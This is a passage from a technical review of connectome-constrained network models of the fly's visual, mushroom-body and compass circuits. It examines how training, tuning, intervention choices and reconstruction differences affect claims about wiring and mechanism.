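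Near a good solution, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl, steep in stiff directions and shallow in soft ones. After t steps of gradient descent, the measured gap between a null graph and the real wiring is

gap = (L_N − L_R) + ½ Σ λᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2t) dᵢ²

L_N and L_R are the lowest losses the two wirings can reach, so the first term is the true difference. The rest is leftover error from the unsuitable starting point. Here λᵢ is the curvature of the null graph's loss in direction i, dᵢ is how far its best parameters lie from the starting ones in that direction, and η is the learning rate.

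For example, graph A might be exactly as good as the real wiring, but with its best parameters 10 units away in a soft direction (λ = 0.01). Graph B is truly worse by 0.2, but its best parameters are only 1 unit away in a stiff direction (λ = 1). With η at 0.1, the measured gaps are:

| Steps | Graph A (equal to the real wiring) | Graph B (worse by 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
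| 500 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

After 50 steps, graph B has finished adapting while graph A has hardly begun, so A looks much worse than B even though it is the better graph. After 500 steps, A again looks better than B, but a researcher who stopped there would still think A was worse than the real wiring.

### A mirrored fly

To test this in flyvis, Liu needed a wiring that differs from the fly's but is known to be nearly as good. Liu made one by reversing the direction of every connection's offset across the eye. A cell that received input from the column above now receives it from the column below. This rotates the whole network by 180°. With unchanged physiology and a suitably rotated readout, the mirrored network performs as well on the usual videos as the original does on upside-down ones. Liu computed the mirrored network's error exactly and found that it exceeded the original's on the usual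 videos by a median of only 0.07 across models.

Liu also made a spatial shuffle, which kept the synapse counts between each pair of cell types but scattered them among the possible offsets. This destroys the spatial pattern of each cell's inputs, and no equally good solution is known for the shuffled wiring. A fair test should therefore rank the mirror above the shuffle, unless the shuffle has an unusually good solution that nobody has found.

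Shared tuning had the opposite effect in all 50 published flyvis models. The table shows median errors in estimating motion. For comparison, a network that always predicts no motion has an error of 5.77.

| Further training | Real | Mirrored | Spatially shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25 | 7.01 | 5.74 |
| 2,000 updates, readout only | 5.21 | 5.72 | 5.40 |
| 2,000 updates, all parameters | 5.26 | 5.71 | 5.50 |
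| 20,000 updates, all parameters | 5.33 | 5.60 | 5.47 |
| Known solution | 5.25 | 5.36 | – |

Before retraining, the mirrored network did worse than a network that detects no motion. The likely reason is that its cells still detect motion but now prefer the opposite direction, while the readout interprets them as before. If the true motion is an arrow of length 1, predicting no motion gives an error of 1, but predicting the same arrow backwards gives an error of 2. Mirroring also worsened performance most in the models that had learned the task best (a correlation of 0.74), which fits this explanation because reversing a more accurate prediction produces a larger error.

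Retraining narrowed the gap but left the order unchanged. After 20,000 updates, the mirror still ranked below the shuffle in all five models that Liu tested. When Liu ran one model for 100,000 updates, the mirror passed the shuffle, but mainly because the shuffle and the real network had started to get worse. The mirror was still last when Liu compared the lowest error each network had reached.

The mirror can reach its known solution by changing only the readout, so its poor results come from the training, not the wiring. Slow progress along soft directions would explain them, but Liu did not measure the curvature of flyvis, and the software uses Adam instead of plain gradient descent. The low learning rate is another possible cause. It started at 0.00005, so 2,000 updates could move each weight by at most about 0.1, which may be too little to reverse the readout.

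### The same problems in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers often tune a new method more carefully than the older one they compare it with. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. But adjusting only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could make training up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup shrank to about 1.1 times for the largest models in the study.

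Giving every optimiser the same settings was also unfair. Lion, an optimiser similar to AdamW, worked best with about six times as much weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights during training. Giving two wirings the same physiology is much like giving two optimisers the same settings. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers, points out that the bias can also work against a new method if the settings suit AdamW. The timing of the comparison matters too, because Wen and colleagues found that two optimisers could swap places late in training, which made a ranking from the middle of a run unreliable.

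Careful tuning has shrunk claimed differences in other areas too. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) compared loss functions for teaching networks which images are similar. The differences in performance became much smaller when each loss function's settings were properly tuned.

Pruning research has directly measured how much inherited weights matter. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed whole groups of units from image-recognition networks, then either continued training with the inherited weights or trained the smaller network from scratch. Training from scratch did as well or better. One pruned network reached 93.41% accuracy with inherited weights and 93.78% when trained from scratch with as much computation as the original large network. The exception was removing individual weights from networks trained on ImageNet, a large image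 collection, where the inherited weights helped.

Later work has qualified this result. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion for removing groups of units. It compared several learning-rate schedules for the inherited weights, so the disagreement may be due to tuning. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison by halving an 8-billion-parameter language model in several ways. The table shows average accuracy for two of these methods. A token is a word or part of a word.

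| Pruning method | Pruned, then trained on 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing whole channels (Minitron) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Removing individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

With equal further training, the pruned models that inherited their weights clearly outperformed the network trained from scratch. When that network was trained on as much data as the whole pruning process had used, it did better than one pruned model and came within a point of the other. When training is short, the advantage of inherited weights can therefore be mistaken for the advantage of a better architecture.

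*Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a counterpart to the mirrored fly as well. A mask found by pruning one trained network worked poorly for a second network that began from different random weights. When the team matched the two networks' neurons by their activity and rearranged the mask to fit, the second network did better. The original mask had worked poorly partly because corresponding neurons were in different places in the two networks. Rearranging it did not fully solve the problem, because the second network still needed some training without the mask first.

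Separate tuning is usually enough for optimisers and pruned networks, because engineers can use whatever settings work best. A fly can't choose its physiology this way. In the mushroom body, separate tuning still gave the real wiring an advantage, but that advantage depended on the wrong mix of active cells.

### How far the results reach

This is a single study, and its models are simple. The mushroom-body and compass models represent each neuron's activity as a firing rate, without individual spikes, and Liu varied only a few quantities in each. Liu chose the ranges for these quantities based on the literature. The data-limited result for the mushroom body also rests on few cases. In the repeat experiment, only 11 of the 200 physiologies both satisfied the limit set by the data and let the real-wiring model learn well.

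Data-limited tuning was possible for only one quantity in one circuit. The compass had no comparable measurements, so its results rely on shared and separate tuning. This problem will be common because few circuits have recordings of every cell type under the conditions the model simulates.

Where such data exist, simple measurements can reveal a large mismatch between model and fly. When Minnick and colleagues ran their brain-and-nerve-cord model with the published parameters, a typical odour activated 68% of Kenyon cells, compared with 5–10% in a real fly. Reducing the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength lowered the median to 6.8%. The team had set its target range (3–15%) before trying different strengths, which made it harder to choose a value just because it made the simulated fly behave well.

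None of the three comparisons corrects for where the strong connections fall in a null graph. Bertamini and colleagues showed that this placement alone can create or hide an advantage, and they recommend averaging over at least 25 ways of assigning the weights. The error can occur even when each wiring is tuned fairly.

For flyvis, the most direct test would be to train the real and rewired networks from scratch until they stop improving. Liu tried this with the real wiring for 250,000 updates and reached an error of 5.59, worse than most of the published models, whose errors range from 5.13 to 5.74. Because the procedure did not match the original training even on the fly's own wiring, Liu did not use it to compare null graphs.

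## Whether explanations survive retraining, intervention and a second reconstruction

Liu's experiments showed that a modeller's assumptions can determine which wiring scores better. The explanation of how a network works can also change, even when its score doesn't. In flyvis, T4c cells preferred upward motion in some of the 50 models and downward motion in others, with almost the same task error. An explanation based on one trained model might therefore fail when researchers retrain the model, disable the same cells in another way, or build a model from another map of the same circuit.

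### Retraining the same model

*Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii, 2026) reports that groups of flyvis models retrained under nominally identical conditions performed the task similarly well. But the models with the lowest task error did not reliably have the tuning that biologists had recorded, and small differences in error could change which cluster of models ranked first. This weakens one argument for flyvis. Its authors had told their referees that the cluster with the correct T4c tuning ranked first, but it led by only about 0.4%, and another round of training might have reversed the order.

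In *FlyHack*, Aashish Dhawan examined each of the 50 published flyvis models, which all have eight T4 and T5 subtypes. The preferred direction was within 45° of the real fly's in 190 of the 400 cases, compared with 100 expected by chance. Models with lower task error did only slightly better (a correlation of −0.33 between error and the number of correct subtypes).

The models also differed in which cells they needed. Dhawan silenced everything except 21 cell types (the photoreceptors, the lamina cells L1–L5, and T4 and T5), then restored other types one at a time, choosing whichever helped most. A model passed if at least six of its eight T4 and T5 subtypes kept at least half of their original direction selectivity and stayed within 45° of their original preferred direction. Only 25 of the 50 models passed within 15 additions. The restored types included Mi1 in all 25 of these models and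 TmY15, a type outside the textbook motion pathway, in 23, but Mi4 in only 17 and Mi9 in only 16.

The 32 cell types of the textbook pathway passed in 4 of the 50 models. Dhawan had predicted that they would pass in at least seven of the ten models with the lowest error, but they passed in one. The textbook cells matter, because random sets of the same size scored zero in 989 of 1,000 draws, but they are rarely enough by themselves in this model.

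Even silencing T4 and T5, the motion detectors, had effects that varied across models. In 40 models, the readout could then reproduce the intact model's answer on at most two of eight test clips, but in two models it could still do so on six. T4 and T5 supply 8 of the readout's 34 input types, so the failures may be partly due to the readout losing some of its usual inputs.

### Removing one class of connections at a time

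In ten of the models, Dhawan disabled each of the 604 classes of connections (one per connected pair of cell types) in turn and measured how much the model's motion output changed. If a model outputs a speed of 10 when intact and 6 without a class, the effect of that class is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4.

The result depends on what replaces the removed signal. Dhawan tried replacing it with nothing, with its average during other clips, and with the signal the same connections carry during a different movement. Cutting a connection that carries a steady background signal may silence its target, while replacing the signal with its average keeps the background and removes only the changes. On ordinary moving stripes, an average of 6.6 of the 20 most important classes stayed in the top 20 with all three replacements.

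Researchers often estimate such effects instead of measuring them, because large networks have too many connections to test individually. One method, edge attribution patching, uses the slope of the output with respect to each connection to predict the effect of removing it. Dhawan checked these predictions against all 604 measured effects. For moving stripes, estimates designed for complete removal had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the measured effects of complete removal, but only 0.19 with the effects of replacing signals by their averages. Estimates designed for averages raised the second correlation to 0.88. Even the mismatched estimates ranked most of the important classes highly, so the method can produce a useful list of candidates even when its estimates of the effect sizes are wrong.

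Replacing signals with unsuitable values can also make a circuit look far simpler than it is. Dhawan kept the signals from a few classes and replaced the others with their averages from the same clip. In 16 of 20 searches, a median of 4.5 classes seemed enough to reproduce the network's answers on at least six of the eight clips. But 13 of these 16 sets contained no route from the photoreceptors to the readout, so the image couldn't have reached the readout through them. The replacement signals differed from clip to clip and so carried information about the answer. When Dhawan removed the other signals without replacing them, no set of up to 60 classes met the six-clip threshold in any of the ten models.

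### Describing a circuit by its cells or its connections

A successful set of cell types can suggest a small circuit if one counts cell types, or a large one if one counts connection classes. In the ten models that Dhawan examined most closely, the search by cell type succeeded in six, after adding four to nine types. Those types brought in 71–164 connection classes, but the circuits still passed the test after Dhawan removed 74–91% of these, leaving 13–31. So even if a model needs four particular cell types, it may not need most of their connections.

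The result also depends on the criteria for passing. The test checked the cells' selectivity and preferred direction but not the strength of their responses. When Dhawan also required the difference between responses to preferred and opposite motion to be between half and twice the intact model's, only two of the six cell-type sets still passed.

Liu also mentions representational geometry, which describes how much a network's responses differ from one stimulus to another. It doesn't require the same neuron to do the same job in every network, so it can reveal similarities that a comparison of individual neurons would miss. *Representational geometry as a fidelity metric for connectome-constrained networks* (Zhou and Hasler, 2026) used it to compare the flyvis ensemble with versions whose weights were shuffled.

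But two models can have the same geometry and different mechanisms. Suppose an upward edge activates T4c at 1 and T4d at 0, while a downward edge does the opposite. If the two cells swap preferences in another model, the responses to the two edges are exactly as far apart as before, so this measure would not detect the kind of reversal that divided the flyvis models. Networks with shuffled weights, like null graphs, are a demanding test only if they get their own training or tuning.

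### Behaviour that other networks share

Reproducing an illusion that flies see supports an explanation based on a model's wiring only if networks without that wiring don't reproduce it. In the reverse-phi illusion, a pattern moves in steps and switches between light and dark at each step, and both flies and people see it move backwards. Dhawan tested all 50 flyvis models and 15 convolutional networks trained on the same film with such patterns. At one speed and stripe width, the output indicated backward motion in 37 of the 50 flyvis models, but also in 13 of the 15 convolutional networks. With narrower stripes, the flyvis count fell from 46 to 25 when the pattern's speed was reduced by a third, and Dhawan could not explain the drop.

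Neither kind of network reproduced a second illusion. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeating brightness gradients, and they turn the other way if the gradients are reversed. None of the flyvis models responded correctly to both versions.

Garcia-Duran and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation for reverse-phi. They designed textures that made a flyvis-based model miss an object on a collision course. These textures reversed the same cue as the illusion. The cue compares the brightness at one point with the brightness a moment later at the next point outwards. A texture optimised to reverse this cue, without using the network, also made the network fail. This is good evidence that the model relies on the cue. But the cue is a property of the image, so any motion detector that uses it should be vulnerable, whatever its wiring. The team also worked with a single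 model, so the explanation still needs testing across the ensemble.

The choice of comparison network also affected Dhawan's measurements of robustness. The table shows the smallest change to each pixel that reversed the reported direction of moving stripes, as a share of the stripes' contrast.

| Network | Parameters | Contrast 0.5 | Contrast 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvis, with readout | 8,161 | 27% | 23% |
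| Small convolutional | 8,161 | 14% | 13% |
| Medium convolutional | 50,002 | 19% | 24% |
| Large convolutional | 988,418 | 19% | 25% |

Flyvis looks about twice as robust when compared only with the small network, but the larger networks match it at low contrast. The figures for the larger networks come from only two training runs per size.

### Nine versions of the fly's compass

All these tests of flyvis use the same reconstructed wiring. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila asked how much a different reconstruction matters. They extracted the compass circuit from maps of four flies: the male map, FlyWire, the hemibrain (an older map of most of a central brain), and a map of a female's brain and nerve cord. They also made five alternative versions by changing one step in processing the same fly's data, such as the software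 that detects synapses. The versions had 409 to 434 neurons and 15,440 to 33,783 connections.

To compare two versions, Yad and Nabila arranged the neurons by compass heading and measured, for each pathway, the share of synapses that linked cells a given angle apart. If 50% of a pathway's synapses go to cells for the same heading and 50% to their neighbours in one version, but the split is 60% and 40% in the other, the distance between the versions for that pathway is 0.10. The overall distance is a weighted average across pathways.

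| What changed | Distance |
|---|---|
| Filtering of weak connections, same fly | 0.022 and 0.038 |
| Proofreading, same fly | 0.000 and 0.104 |
| Synapse-detection software, same fly | 0.084 and 0.090 |
| The fly | 0.108 to 0.212 |

Changing the detection software altered the measured wiring by about 80% of the difference between the two most similar flies. Proofreading made two releases of the map of the female's brain and nerve cord differ by 0.104, which is almost as large as the difference between those two flies. People had finished correcting this circuit before the earlier of the two male releases, so those releases did not differ.

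The exact proportions depend on the distance measure. On three other measures, changing the software produced a difference 56% to 115% as large as the smallest difference between flies, while the proofreading difference fell to 15% on one of these measures. The distances between flies also include reconstruction differences, because only one pair of maps came from related processing pipelines. Researchers therefore can't attribute a difference between two connectomes to the animals unless someone has measured how much difference reconstruction alone can produce.

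### Moving a trained model to another map

Yad and Nabila then trained networks with the compass wiring of each of the four flies to remember a heading after the cue disappeared. Of 40 networks, 36 learned the task, with errors of 0.3–1.6° after 40 steps. But making every weight 1% larger or smaller raised the error to 10–28° in the networks tested, and a 2% change raised it to 21–51°.

The networks are probably sensitive to weight changes because they hold a heading through feedback that neither grows nor fades. A loop that retains exactly 100% of a signal at each step can store it indefinitely. After 40 steps at 99%, only 67% of the signal remains, while at 101% it grows by almost half. Training had brought the networks very close to 100%, and changing all the weights moved them away from it. Networks with shuffled wiring were just as sensitive, so this fragility isn't specific to the fly's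 connections.

Such networks were unlikely to work on another map. When Yad and Nabila copied the trained parameters onto another fly's wiring, the typical error was 82–92°, close to the 90° expected from guessing. Even restoring the weak connections that one processing pipeline had filtered out of the same male fly's map raised the error to 13–74°.

Training with random disturbances made the networks more robust but less precise. At the disturbance level used for further tests, their typical error on their own wiring was 11.7°. Yad and Nabila moved these networks to other maps and then readjusted about 30 gains, one per cell type.

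| What differed between maps | Error before readjusting | Error after | Share below 30° after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 45° | 8° | 92% |
| Synapse-detection software | 83° | 61° | 33% |
| The fly | 88° | 57° | 21% |

Readjustment largely repaired the damage from differences in filtering, but not from larger differences. After readjustment, changing the software did about as much damage as changing the fly. Networks trained separately on each fly's wiring learned the task in much the same way, with activity arranged in a ring, so this damage doesn't mean that the wirings support different mechanisms. A particular set of parameters fails to transfer between wirings, just as flyvis parameters fitted to the real wiring failed on its mirror image.

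### Does a lasting bump need the real wiring?

Before the main study, Yad and Nabila ran a pilot with the male fly's wiring and two degree-preserving shuffles of it. The "full" shuffle moved 70% of the connections. The table shows the range of errors across two or three runs.

| Wiring | Trained gains | After 40 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | One per neuron | 0.6–0.7° | 4.4–5.3° |
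| 25% shuffled | One per neuron | 3.6–4.5° | 13.5–17.2° |
| Fully shuffled | One per neuron | 1.1–1.9° | 3.6–6.8° |
| Real | One per cell type | 1.1–1.2° | 17.5–18.0° |
| 25% shuffled | One per cell type | 7.4–8.9° | 25.3–32.9° |
| Fully shuffled | One per cell type | 1.0–4.9° | 4.2–9.3° |

Over 40 steps, the fully shuffled networks held a heading about as well as the real wiring and better than the partly shuffled networks. With one gain per cell type, the fully shuffled networks were clearly better than the real wiring after 200 steps. Every shuffled run learned the task, but one real-wiring run of each kind never did, and the table leaves those runs out.

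Liu seemed to find the opposite. Across the range of physiological settings tested, the real wiring often maintained a bump of activity, but fully rewired versions never did.

Neither the length of the test nor the type of shuffle explains the disagreement well. The fully shuffled networks were still within 10° after 200 steps, and both studies used degree-preserving rewiring. Separate gains for every neuron, which Liu suggests as an explanation, can't fully explain it either, because the shuffled networks also succeeded with one gain per cell type.

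In Yad and Nabila's networks, however, training also set individual biases for many neurons, the weights that carried the cue into the circuit, and the readout that decoded the circuit's activity. Training could therefore use whatever loop the shuffled wiring happened to contain and fit the readout to get headings from it. Liu varied only six quantities for the whole circuit and supplied the same kind of bump to every wiring. A network that can't learn to use a new loop gains nothing from a more thorough shuffle, which may also explain why partial damage was worse than full shuffling in the pilot but not in Liu's sweep. In that sweep, circuits with only one set of connections shuffled still held a bump at 5–10% of settings.

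The studies also defined success differently. Yad and Nabila measured the error in the remembered heading, while Liu required a compact bump that neither died nor spread. The fully shuffled networks might well have failed Liu's test, because their activity lay on a distorted loop rather than the round ring that formed with the real wiring. But Liu's test allows larger errors. The memory score is the cosine of the error, and the real wiring's best score was 0.88, equivalent to a steady error of about 28°. Yad and Nabila's networks had errors of up to 28° after a 1% change in their weights, so most of them might still have counted as successes for Liu. This helps explain why the real wiring looked so fragile in one study but worked across a wide range of settings in the other.

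Both studies therefore support the claim that the real wiring favours a ring-shaped memory, but only Liu's supports the stronger claim that the circuit needs this wiring to hold a heading. A direct test would train only Liu's six quantities, separately for each shuffled wiring, and score the results both ways.

### What a mechanistic claim needs

A claim about mechanism is much more convincing if it holds in most of the trained models, under several reasonable interventions, and in models built from other maps of the circuit. Researchers should retune each model to its own map before comparing models across maps, or they may only rediscover that parameters don't transfer from one map to another.

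Guan and colleagues came closest to testing an explanation on a second reconstruction in their study of walking, which used maps of two male flies and no trained weights. They chose three overall settings separately for each network. To measure how consistently neurons that excite one leg muscle group inhibit the opposing one, they calculated every neuron's influence on each group and took the negative of the correlation between the two influences. The score was 0.48 in one fly, 0.38 in the other, and below zero in every rewired network. Scores for 20 pairs of muscle groups also followed a similar pattern in the two flies (a correlation of 0.82).

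Swapping inputs between opposing muscle groups had abolished the alternation, but it had also changed how much excitation and inhibition each motor neuron received. When the team swapped only inputs of similar strength, about half of the alternation survived, which seemed to weaken the claim. The team then noticed that this version had moved only half as much input between the groups as the original. A further version moved the full amount while changing the motor neurons' total inputs by only 2–4%, and the alternation disappeared in both flies. The second fly still missed some of the criteria the team had set in advance. For example, only 69–77% of its rhythmic motor neurons stayed rhythmic, below the required 80%.

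Flyvis has not had a comparable test on a second map. Its wiring comes from two partial reconstructions, but complete maps of the fly's visual system now exist. Researchers could rebuild the model from each map, train a new ensemble, and repeat Dhawan's 604 interventions to see which connections matter every time.
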